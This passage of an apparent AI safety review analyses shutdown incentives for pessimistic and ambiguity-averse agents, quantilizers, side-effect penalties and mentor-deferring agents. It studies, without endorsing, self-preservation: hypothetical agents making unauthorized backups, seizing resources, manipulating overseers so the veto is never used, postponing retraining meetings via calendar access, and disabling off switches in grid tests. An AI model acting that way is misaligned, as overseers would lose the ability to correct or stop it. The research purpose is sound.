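An agent that thinks the interaction might end in death plays safe, while one that treats the end as ignorance about what comes next takes the risk. Under the ignorance interpretation, shifting all the rewards by the same amount doesn't change the agent's choices, because the worst continuation shifts too. If rewards run from −1 to 0, an agent that scores termination as death welcomes it, but one that assumes the worst continuation expects −1 forever and tries to avoid it. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify such pessimism. To predict a maxmin agent's attitude to shutdown, we therefore also need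 to know what it thinks happens afterwards.

Experience can also change the shutdown risk an agent plans for. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes ever more confident that its usual behaviour is safe, because it can only observe histories in which it survived. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer initially thinks it equally likely that compliance carries a 10% risk of shutdown at every review or no risk. After surviving 20 reviews, it puts the risk at the next one at about 1.1% and prefers Comply to Insure. A maxmin agent that keeps both hypotheses in its credal set and updates each separately still plans for a 10% risk and chooses Insure, because its survival hasn't ruled out the 10% hypothesis.

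### When people change the agent instead

People can also retrain an agent without shutting it down. Bostrom listed keeping one's present goals as a convergent instrumental value, since an agent that acquires new goals will probably stop pursuing its old ones. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats shutdown and modification together as a veto that people hold over an agent's goal. If an agent regards its goal as settled and sees no use in correction, the veto reduces how much of that goal it can expect to achieve, for almost any goal.

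How strongly an agent resists modification depends on how it scores its successor. Suppose the overseers in the three-option case, with the same 2–30% probability, retrain a compliant agent instead of shutting it down, and let it keep its 100 units. An agent that has made a backup still ends up with 1 unit if they stop it. Let m be the value, by the present agent's standards, of what its successor would do with the 100 units.

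| How the agent sees its successor | Value of m | Worst case under Comply | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ruin | 1 | 70.3 | Insure |
| As ambiguous | Between 20 and 100 | 76 | Insure |
| As an ordinary continuation of itself | 100 | 100 | Comply |

The agent complies if it is sure that m is at least 74. A developer could reduce resistance by guaranteeing that retraining would preserve most of what the agent cares about, but that would not help if the agent's goals were the problem. An agent might also accept any one of ten small updates but refuse the whole series, because ten updates that each preserve 97% of the value of its work leave about 74% in total.

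Ambiguity about the successor matters even if the agent knows that its chance of retraining is 10% under Comply and its chance of shutdown is 1% under Insure. An expected-utility maximizer that expects m to average 60 complies, since Comply is worth 96 units and Insure about 94. A maxmin agent that can't rule out an m of 20 chooses Insure, because its worst case under Comply is 92.

An agent might also doubt its present goals. Suppose it can't rule out that, if it carried on unchanged, its 100 units would be worth only 50 by the standards it is supposed to serve, but it is sure that a corrected successor would achieve at least 50. Complying then guarantees 50, while a backup would use up resources to protect goals that might be wrong, so the agent complies. Clark similarly accepts that agents unsure of their objectives would prefer to defer if the people correcting them were rational enough.

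According to Clark, an agent that considers its goal settled would still have this incentive even if the goal were correctly specified as promoting human welfare. The goal would rule out destroying humanity, but the agent would still have a reason to manage people so that they never used their veto. If ten overseers hold the veto in a population of 10 million, and everyone's welfare counts equally, ruining the lives of all ten would set back the agent's goal by only a millionth. The agent would do so for any larger gain if the harm didn't spread and it saw no benefit in being overseen. Clark acknowledges that the strength of the incentive remains unknown, and that researchers disagree about how common settled goals are in real systems.

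### From self-preservation to catastrophe

A reason to resist shutdown isn't enough to make catastrophe likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that proponents of the catastrophe argument must also show that it is difficult to build competent agents that shut down on request when continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe. They usually argue that survival helps an agent achieve almost any goal. But an agent may have several goals, and survival could help with one while conflicting with another, such as respecting people's wishes. An existential catastrophe would defeat many goals, so a general interest in survival doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown when continuing to run would lead to one.

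For a worst-case agent, this objection depends on what counts towards L, the loss from its worst mistake. If a catastrophe would destroy things the agent cares about, L probably exceeds D, so the agent has reason to defer or stop. If a catastrophe would destroy nothing the agent cares about, its pessimism doesn't protect people.

Thorstad also discusses a formal result from Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), which proves that, under a few seemingly harmless conditions, an agent will often interfere with its shutdown button, either to stop people from pressing it or to get them to press it, even when interfering has significant downsides. One condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies that a shutdown request changes the agent's situation, because the request is evidence that continuing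 would be dangerous, and an agent that respects people's wishes also has a reason not to defy it. He compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told.

Using the earlier scores (G = 10, L = 100 and q = 10%), suppose an agent thinks there is at most a 5% chance that its action is a mistake. If people who are wrong 10% of the time ask it to shut down, that limit rises to about 32%. The worst-case value of carrying on falls to about −25, so the agent obeys if shutdown is worth −20 but refuses if it is worth −50. Thorstad's argument from evidence therefore weakens as the loss from shutdown grows, and is weakest for agents that treat shutdown as ruin.

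Thorstad also criticizes Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about trained agents for assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have produced the right behaviour in training. Under that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes might have an even chance of stealing an albino one. Thorstad argues that current systems generalize much better than this, though imperfectly, so they could also learn to honour shutdown requests in unfamiliar situations.

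Thorstad's remaining concern is how much preventing resistance reduces an agent's performance. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes one motive for avoiding shutdown. In small simulated grids, these agents collect as many coins as they can in the time available, but choose at random whether to press a button that would give them more time. Thorstad points out that an agent that always pressed the button could collect more coins, and that the trained agents' loss grows without limit as the extra time becomes more valuable. But an agent with no preference about run length would have no reason to spend 5 units on a backup just to keep running longer.

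## Pessimistic agents that defer to people or to a default action

An unauthorized backup appeals to a cautious agent because it is the safest option the agent can find. Designers can try to offer a safer one, such as letting a trusted person decide, acting as people usually act, or leaving things as they would be without the agent. If the agent measures danger relative to one of these baselines, it sees gathering resources as a risk rather than a protection, though how well this works depends on the baseline.

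### Asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that plans for the worst but can ask for help. It starts with a list of world-models, each of which gives probabilities for what the agent will observe next and what reward (between 0 and 1) it will receive. It updates the models' probabilities by Bayes's rule. To make a decision, it adds models to a "credal set", most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the plan whose worst-case expected reward across this set is highest.

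In this invented example, the agent compares a familiar method with a new one:

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar method | Value of new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 15% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 4% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 1% | 0 | 0 |

An expected-utility maximizer would choose the new method, which is worth about 0.83 on average, compared with 0.59 for the familiar one. With β = 0.9, the pessimistic agent keeps only models A and B and also chooses the new method. With β = 0.98, it keeps C as well, so it prefers the familiar method. With β = 0.995, it keeps all four models, and both methods have a worst-case value of 0.

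When every plan has a worst-case value of 0, the agent defers to a mentor, who chooses its next action. The mentor can be a person or a program that the designers already trust. The agent also defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better. To check this, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random from its current beliefs, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an agent with a worst-case value of 0.6 that draws a value of 0.8 for the mentor defers 10% of the time.

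Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's probability of asking the mentor falls towards 0 over time, and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't apply its pessimism to the mentor, since it judges the mentor's prospects with a randomly drawn model rather than the worst-case one. In the worst-case version of the off-switch game, a very pessimistic agent never strictly preferred to defer to someone who might err. Pessimism alone doesn't explain why Cohen and Hutter's agent defers, because its designers wrote a separate rule that makes it defer.

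### The bound on unprecedented events

The main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. For each such event, we can define a catastrophe model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens, after which rewards are 0 forever. This model and the true one make the same predictions until then, so experience can't rule out the catastrophe model without also counting against the true one. While the catastrophe model remains in the credal set, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another action or asks its mentor.

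Let w be the prior probability of the true model, and let the catastrophe model start with c times as much. The catastrophe model can drop out of the credal set only if its probability falls to 1 − β or less, which requires the true model's probability to fall to (1 − β)/c. A standard result in probability theory limits how often the truth can look this implausible. The chance that its probability ever falls to a fraction f of its starting value is at most f. So

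probability that the agent causes the event for the first time ≤ (1 − β)/(cw)

The bound applies even if nobody can describe the event in advance or recognize it when it happens. But cw, the prior probability of the catastrophe model, may be tiny. With β = 0.95, the bound provides no guarantee unless the agent initially assigns that model a probability above 5%.

Cohen and Hutter point out that a period of mentor-led actions can raise the probability of the true model before the agent starts acting alone. Suppose it has reached 1/2, and c halves with every additional bit of information needed to describe the event. To keep the risk at 1%, the agent can then leave out only this much probability:

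| Bits needed to describe the event | Largest acceptable 1 − β |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 205,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 210 million |
| 40 | 1 in 220 trillion |

Every action is unprecedented if we describe it in enough detail, so an agent with an extremely high β may find a model that predicts catastrophe for almost any action. Raising β therefore protects against more specific dangers but makes the agent ask for help more often.

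The proof also assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list, that the list contains the relevant catastrophe models, and that real rewards never fall to 0. The guarantee doesn't restrict what the mentor does or stop the agent from repeating an event that has already happened. Running the agent also takes far too much computation unless its list of models is very simple.

Still, Cohen and Hutter show that, with the same probability as in the bound, causing an unprecedented event isn't instrumentally useful to the agent, because in the worst case it can expect no reward afterwards. Suppose that in the three-option case nobody has ever made an unauthorized backup or seized resources, and the agent keeps the catastrophe models for both. Insure and Seize then have a worst-case value of 0. If the agent is sure that the chance of shutdown under Comply is 10%, Comply is worth about 90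 units even if the agent expects no reward after shutdown, so it complies. If shutdown is certain under Comply, all three options are worth 0 and the mentor decides.

An agent can follow precedent at every step and still end up behaving very differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, and an observer would eventually be almost certain that the agent wasn't flipping a fair coin. This is harmless and even useful with coins, but it would be less welcome if the agent were gradually changing what people read or believed.

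### Choosing from the top of a distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler way of staying close to ordinary behaviour, using an agent called a quantilizer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarises her work in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q.

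To see why this limits harm, let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up what remains, so Q(a) can't be more than D(a)/q. If each action has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

expected cost = the sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × the sum of D(a)c(a)

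With q = 10%, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution, even if the designers don't know which actions are costly. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other strategy offers a better guarantee when hidden costs have no upper limit.

Suppose people in the agent's position would choose Comply 98.9% of the time, Insure 1% and Seize 0.1%. The quantilizer ranks the options by expected units, so Seize comes first. The harm to other people is 10 for an unauthorized backup and 1,000 for an attempted seizure.

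| q | Comply | Insure | Seize | Expected cost | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 89% | 10% | 1% | 11 | 11 |
| 1% | 0 | 90% | 10% | 109 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 1,100 |

At q = 0.1%, the bound is higher than the harm expected if seizure were certain, so it provides no protection. It also provides no protection against any catastrophe whose probability under the base distribution is q or higher. The retargetability theorems also apply to quantilizers, so designers can't assume that choosing randomly among good options will remove the tendency to seek power.

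A risk-averse quantilizer that ranked the options by CARA utility with α = 0.01 would put Seize last and never choose it at q = 10%. But it would still choose Insure 10% of the time at q = 10%, and always at q = 1%.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, a takeover might require ten steps, each of which a person would take 10% of the time, independently of the others. A person would complete it once in 10 billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 10% that chose each step separately, and ranked the dangerous step first every time, would always complete it. If it instead quantilized whole plans, the probability would be at most 1 in a billion. But designers would then need a base distribution over long plans, and most plans that people could demonstrate would be shorter.

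An agent that accepts any good enough outcome might build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation were very unlikely under its base distribution. That reply is weaker if people often delegate to powerful AI systems, because a quantilizer that imitates them might do so too.

The guarantee also depends on hidden effects being mostly bad. If actions can have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms, we learn little from the base distribution's average. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden value of 1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is 0, but the top fraction might contain only the harmful actions. Carey shows that imitation is then the only strategy with any guarantee.

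Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed goals. Ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the flaw in all three. In the hopping task, for example, the learner earned reward for leaning forward, so it fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers did better than these learners in every task, but they clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 1%. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. One likely difficulty is a shortage of examples, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

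In a comment thread on the Forethought newsletter about *Risk-Averse AIs*, one of the proposal's defenders said that quantilization was similar in spirit to the proposal, but that how to train a quantilizer was "an open problem".

### Penalties for changing the world

Another approach leaves the agent maximizing, but subtracts a penalty for its side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

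reward for the task − λ × d(s, s′)

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One way to measure the difference d is relative reachability. Let R(s, x) be how easily the agent can get from s to another state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

d(s, s′) = the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

This penalty grows as the agent makes more states harder to reach, so it is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same in both cases, because neither can be undone.

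Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed, instead compares how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals from s and from s′. In the form that penalizes all changes,

d(s, s′) = the average, over the auxiliary goals r, of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

where V_r is the most the agent could achieve on goal r. Turner found that this produced cautious behaviour even with randomly generated goals. His hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue random goals will also stay able to pursue the correct one if its designers specified the wrong one. He reports success in small grids and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, but says that his method doesn't reliably prevent power-seeking.

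These penalties differ in whether they count gains in ability as well as losses, which changes the agent's choice in the three-option case. Suppose the agent's reward and its ability to pursue other goals both equal its expected units, and Comply is the baseline. A penalty on all changes is about 4λ for Insure and 410λ for Seize, so the agent complies if λ is above 1. A penalty on losses alone is zero for both, so the agent chooses Seize however large λ is.

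Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018–19, in tests on small grids. In one test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. They penalized the agent based on how its situation differed from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. Whether they measured the difference by relative reachability or attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when they penalized only losses, but not when they penalized both losses and gains. However, penalizing every change may keep the agent from making improvements that people want.

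The choice of baseline mattered just as much. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents in a grid where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. They first used the starting state as the baseline. Under both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because otherwise the customer would have eaten it and the penalty would have counted that irreversible loss against the agent, even though the agent hadn't caused it.

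Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removed this interference but caused another problem. In a second grid, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. Under several of the penalties, it rescued the vase, collected the reward, then put the vase back on the belt to break, because a broken vase matched the baseline in which the agent never acted.

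As a remedy, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action, including its delayed effects, with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box-pushing grids, but the researchers didn't test it on the off-switch grid. They computed reachability between every pair of states, which isn't feasible in larger environments.

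### Incomplete hypotheses and traps

Cohen and Hutter's proofs require the true environment to be on the agent's list. Vanessa Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel for agents that can't consider every form their environment might take, according to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes how infra-Bayesianism builds on imprecise probability, the field that includes credal sets. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* presents it as a framework for agents that don't, or can't, consider the true environment possible when they start learning.

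An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, but an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, a delivery robot might have a good model of the traffic lights but not of other drivers. Its hypothesis would then be a credal set containing every distribution that fits the lights, whatever the drivers do. The robot applies the maxmin rule to this set, so it can use what it knows about the lights without assuming a particular model of the drivers. The framework also covers environments where the agent's treatment now depends on predictions of its later choices, as it might if overseers simulated an AI before releasing it.

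Planning for the worst doesn't solve the problem of traps, which are mistakes the agent can never undo. Suppose an agent has two unmarked buttons. Pressing one gives a reward of 1 forever, pressing the other gives 0 forever, and pressing neither gives 0.1. An expected-utility maximizer that thinks the buttons are equally likely to be good presses one, for an average reward of 0.5 and a 50% chance of ending in the trap. A maxmin agent that can't rule out either arrangement presses neither, so it never learns which button was good. It avoids the trap but earns 0.9 less than an agent that knew which button to press.

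No learning method can guarantee good results here, because the only informative experiment may be fatal. Proofs that an agent will learn to do well therefore usually assume that its mistakes are recoverable or that it gets help. According to Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy proved a performance guarantee in 2019 for environments with traps, but it requires an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one. In the button example, the agent can't safely find the good button alone, but it learns which one is good when a mentor presses it once.

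### Paralysis, bad baselines and interference

An agent that considers enough possibilities will find a terrible worst case for every action, including doing nothing. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent asks a mentor when this happens, and they prove that it will happen only finitely many times. Asking doesn't help much if the mentor is asleep or the decision must be made within half a second.

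Infra-Bayesian agents can avoid one form of paralysis by assigning weights to their hypotheses and assuming the worst only within each one. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.1% to a hypothesis in which nothing it does has any value. If it took the worst case across all its hypotheses, every action would be worth 0. With weights, each action keeps 99.9% of the value it has under the other hypotheses, so the ranking doesn't change. A hypothesis that makes only some actions disastrous will still count against those actions.

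Inaction isn't always a safe default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Since the crash would also ruin the upholstery, a penalty that compares each action with doing nothing wouldn't discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car. They suggest using "follow the road" as the default instead, but say such defaults are hard to define for every task. Quantilizers and pessimistic agents avoid this problem by using human behaviour as the baseline. But they then pick up human habits, which for many people and companies include building reserves, making backups and protecting their positions. A quantilizer trained on the decisions of ambitious executives might accumulate resources because doing so is common in its base distribution.

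A pessimistic agent could also interfere with people to prevent something new. Suppose nobody has ever retrained it. The catastrophe model for retraining, in which rewards stop afterward, gives the agent a reason to avoid being retrained, perhaps by using its ordinary calendar access to keep postponing the engineers' meeting. Postponing a retraining session is also unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so the catastrophe model for postponing starts with less probability. For some values of β, the agent keeps the retraining model and drops the postponing model, and the meeting never takes place. To prevent this, designers could raise β or retrain the agent several times while the mentor is in charge. Once the agent had seen rewards continue after retraining, it could rule out the retraining catastrophe model.

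## Ambiguity aversion and the demand for information

Whether an agent that dislikes unknown probabilities has a strong reason to investigate them depends on its decision rule. Investigating would seem worthwhile, since a pessimistic agent can stop fearing retraining once it has seen what happens afterward. But some ambiguity-averse agents would give up nothing for information that an ordinary maximizer would give up something to get.

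### What one probability is worth

Suppose an agent can take a sure 40 units or a bet that pays 100 with probability p and otherwise nothing. It knows only that p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and it values each unit equally. Before choosing, it can pay to learn p, but not whether the bet will win.

A risk-neutral Bayesian that considers every value of p equally likely would bet, for an average payoff of 50. If it learned p, it would take the sure 40 in the third of cases where p is below 0.4 and bet in the rest, where the bet pays 60 on average. Its overall average would be about 53.3, so learning p is worth about 3.3.

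A maxmin agent takes the sure 40, because the bet might be worth only 20. It would pay nothing to learn p, because in the worst case p turns out to be 0.4 or less and the agent takes the 40 anyway.

An agent using minimax regret chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from what it could have expected if it had known p. Betting falls short by at most 20, when p is 0.2, and the sure 40 falls short by at most 40, when p is 0.8, so the agent bets. Learning p would remove the shortfall, so the agent would pay up to 20 for it. If the agent can randomize, betting with probability 2/3 limits the shortfall to about 13.3, which is then the most it would pay.

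The maxmin agent's indifference extends beyond this bet. If the sure 40 is replaced with a second bet that pays 100 whenever the first one loses, each bet is worth 20 in the worst case. An agent that knew p would pick the likelier winner and have an expected payoff of at least 50. Learning p is therefore worth 30 to an agent that can't randomize, but one that can randomize gets the same guarantee without knowing p by flipping a fair coin to choose between the bets. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some randomization always matches the guarantee from knowing the probabilities if there are finitely many actions and the credal set is closed and contains every mixture of any two of its distributions. Under these conditions, a maxmin agent that can randomize never gains anything, by its own standards, from learning the true probabilities.

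The agent would still pay to learn whether the original bet will win. With that information, it would get 100 with probability p and 40 otherwise. That is worth at least 52, so it would pay up to 12. An AI system using this rule might therefore make no effort to estimate how often its overseers shut systems down, yet put considerable effort into finding out whether they were about to shut it down.

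### Smooth ambiguity aversion

The maxmin rule considers only the worst distribution. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a less extreme rule. The agent gives each distribution π that it considers possible a weight μ(π), and values an action f by

V(f) = the average, weighted by μ, of φ(expected utility of f under π)

If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ flattens as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes ambiguity. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) explains that the curvature of φ produces ambiguity aversion just as the curvature of u produces risk aversion. According to Klibanoff and colleagues, the maxmin rule is the limiting case in which ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

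Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji consider it a strength of their smooth ambiguity model that it separates ambiguity, which is part of the agent's beliefs, from the agent's attitude to ambiguity, which the shape of φ represents. In 2010, the economist Larry Epstein challenged the model with thought experiments based on Ellsberg's urns. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, argues that the model handles these experiments without difficulty.

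To apply the model to the bet, let μ be uniform between 0.2 and 0.8, and let φ(x) = −e^(−θx), where a higher θ means stronger ambiguity aversion. An agent that can't randomize then behaves as follows:

| θ | Choice without learning p | Most it would pay to learn p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bet | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | Bet | 4.0 |
| 0.05 | Bet | 6.5 |
| 0.077 | Indifferent | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | Sure 40 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | Sure 40 | 2.0 |
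| 1 | Sure 40 | 1.0 |

Ambiguity aversion first raises the value of information and then lowers it. While the agent still prefers to bet, learning p protects it from betting when p is low, and it values that protection more as θ rises. Once it prefers the sure 40, the only useful thing it can learn is that the bet is good, and a very ambiguity-averse agent gives little weight to good news. (If the agent can randomize, the peak is about 6.1.) Ambiguity aversion can therefore make an agent more curious if the agent is moderately averse and would otherwise bet.

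### When information looks harmful

An expected-utility maximizer never lowers its expected utility by looking at free information before a decision, a result usually credited to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe how this result conflicts with dilation, in which an agent's range of probabilities for some event gets wider whatever it learns. In 1993 they had worked out which credal sets (sets of probability distributions) are prone to dilation.

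Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent can take a guaranteed 40 or a bet that pays 100 if the coin shows heads. A witness offers to tell the agent how it landed. The witness is equally likely to tell the truth whether the coin shows heads or tails, but the agent knows only that this probability is between 20% and 80%. After a report of heads, the chance of heads equals the chance that the witness is truthful, and after a report of tails, it equals the chance that the witness is lying. Either report therefore replaces a known 50% chance of heads with an unknown chance between 20% and 80%.

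Before hearing the witness's report, a maxmin agent values the bet at 50 and takes it over a sure 40. After either report, it would value the bet at 20 and take the 40 instead. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 10 to avoid hearing the report. It could listen and bet anyway, but only if it can commit to a plan it will later want to abandon.

Dilation occurs only if the agent can't rule out a connection between the event and the evidence. An AI system often won't be able to rule one out when it gets messages from people whose honesty it can't judge. If it followed the maxmin rule and updated each distribution separately, it might prefer blocking those messages to reading and discounting them.

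*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) is more encouraging. It defines the value of an experiment for an agent that sees the data and then chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. It finds that this rule keeps some desirable properties of Bayesian decision theory when the ambiguity has a particular structure.

Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that even when probabilities are known, anyone who violates the independence condition of expected utility will sometimes turn down free information. The condition requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another still prefers the first when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

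Many people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first pair mixed with a 75% chance of getting nothing. Suppose an agent with these preferences has a 25% chance of reaching the second stage of a game, where it can take either the sure 3,000 or the 80% chance of 4,000. If it must choose in advance, it picks the 80% chance. If it first learns that it has reached the second stage, it takes the sure 3,000. From the start, that amounts to a 25% chance of 3,000, which it likes less than a 20% chance of 4,000, so it would rather choose before finding out whether it has reached the second stage.

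Wakker assumes that the information doesn't change what the agent wants and that the agent can't commit itself beforehand. He regards the result as an argument for the independence condition, but someone who finds these preferences reasonable could instead conclude that refusing information is sometimes reasonable. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) narrows the result by proving that perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance condition. Similarly, the agent in the coin example would pay 10 to avoid the witness but up to 20 to see the coin.

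### Learning by trying

In the cases so far, the agent could buy information. Often, though, it can learn about an option only by trying it. Researchers call a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each try brings both a payoff and information that improves later choices.

Suppose the agent now faces the original choice many times, with the same p throughout, and, for simplicity, a single bet reveals p for all later rounds. The Bayesian bets in the first round because it expects 50 instead of 40, and it learns p as a result. A maxmin agent takes the sure 40 in every round. In its worst case, where p is 0.2, trying the bet would lower its expected payoff by 20 and reveal nothing it could use, however many rounds remain. If p is actually 0.8, the agent may therefore never discover it.

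In the smooth model, an agent with θ = 0.1 that applies φ to its expected total over all the rounds, and must either try the bet or not, never tries it, however many rounds remain. But it would pay up to 7 units to be told p before a single round and almost 11 before a very long series, compared with 3.3 for the Bayesian. So it undervalues information that it has to gather by trying the bet, and overvalues the same information when someone provides it.

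In *Ambiguity aversion in multi-armed bandit problems* (2012), the economist Christopher Anderson derived this pattern and tested it in a laboratory. His participants gave up unknown options for smaller sure payments than an optimal player would accept, and offered more than an optimal player would to learn the options' true average payoffs. Because this evidence comes from people, it supports the prediction for an AI system only if the system's attitude to ambiguity resembles theirs.

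Minimax regret has the opposite effect. An agent that never bets could fall short by 40 in every round, so its largest possible regret grows with the number of rounds. If it bets once and then chooses the better option, it can fall short by at most 20 in total. Low regret over a long period therefore requires exploration, so not all cautious rules discourage it equally.

### Why robust agents need a model of the world

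*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses "robust" in a different sense, to describe an agent that keeps its regret low when the environment changes, whatever decision rule produced its behaviour. The paper's well-known theorem seems to point the other way, implying that robust agents must investigate their surroundings. But the maxmin agent that always takes the sure 40 isn't robust in the paper's sense, since it falls 40 short of the best choice when p is 0.8.

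In their setting, an agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on variables in the environment. A shift changes a variable, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. The agent knows which shift has occurred and must choose well without further training. If it chooses optimally under every such shift and every random mixture of them, its choices alone determine a causal model of its environment. The model includes every variable that affects utility, directly or indirectly, and the causal links and probabilities that connect them. If the agent's regret is small but not zero, its choices determine an approximate model that may omit weak links. When regret is low, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

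The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its choice. Suppose a shift makes the original bet lose automatically with probability r. An agent that chooses optimally keeps betting as long as 100(1 − r)p is above 40. If it switches to the sure 40 when r reaches 50%, p must be 80%. An observer who knows the payoffs can therefore infer p from the agent's behaviour, and an agent that behaved this way for every r must somehow have had that information.

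The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the environment and that the decision doesn't affect the relevant variables. It also excludes a negligible set of finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how widely utility varies but not its average. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, like a robot moving tools around a factory.

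Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that handle many goals instead of many environments. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can pursue sequences of up to n subgoals, and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as an optimal agent, its policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

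√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 100 and δ = 10%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when P is 50%. When P is 1%, the error is at most 1.5 points, which is more than P. So a competent agent may know very little about rare events, including the disasters that a cautious agent most wants to avoid. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no such model.

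*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens the assumptions further. Low regret on average is enough, the agent may randomize its choices, and it needn't see the whole state of its environment. The argument works because an agent that often picks the worse of two very unequal bets must have high regret. If one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%, an agent whose success rate is within 3% of the best possible can pick the worse one at most 4% of the time. Nayebi notes that such theorems can't show that an agent must represent distinctions its tasks never test.

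None of these results shows that an agent wants to gather data. They show that an agent needs certain information to behave in certain ways, but not how it got that information. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor moves to a new ward where the patients have received a known treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them by making random decisions, so doing well requires already knowing how the treatment and the diseases interact. When Richens and colleagues tested their theory in a simulated environment with 20 states, they trained their agents on records of random actions. The agents learned better models from longer records, without needing to be curious.

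The theorems do matter for curiosity when the training data are inadequate. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its data don't determine. Observing that two things occur together usually doesn't reveal which causes the other, so someone may have to intervene and see what changes. Developers can run those experiments. If they don't, an agent that cares about performing well in new conditions has a reason to run its own.

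### Inquiry without permission

An agent can often learn by asking a question or reading a document it already has access to. Inquiry becomes a form of power-seeking when it requires getting past an access restriction, using computing time that nobody has allocated, or experimenting on people or systems without permission.

How much an agent will give up to answer a question depends on the stakes. If the payoffs in the original choice were a million times larger, the Bayesian would give up 3.3 million units to learn p. But it will never give up more than it expects to gain from better decisions, so it has no reason to keep studying a question that no longer affects what it does. Salamon's AI, whose goal might depend on unknown physics, is worrying because it has an open question with almost unlimited stakes.

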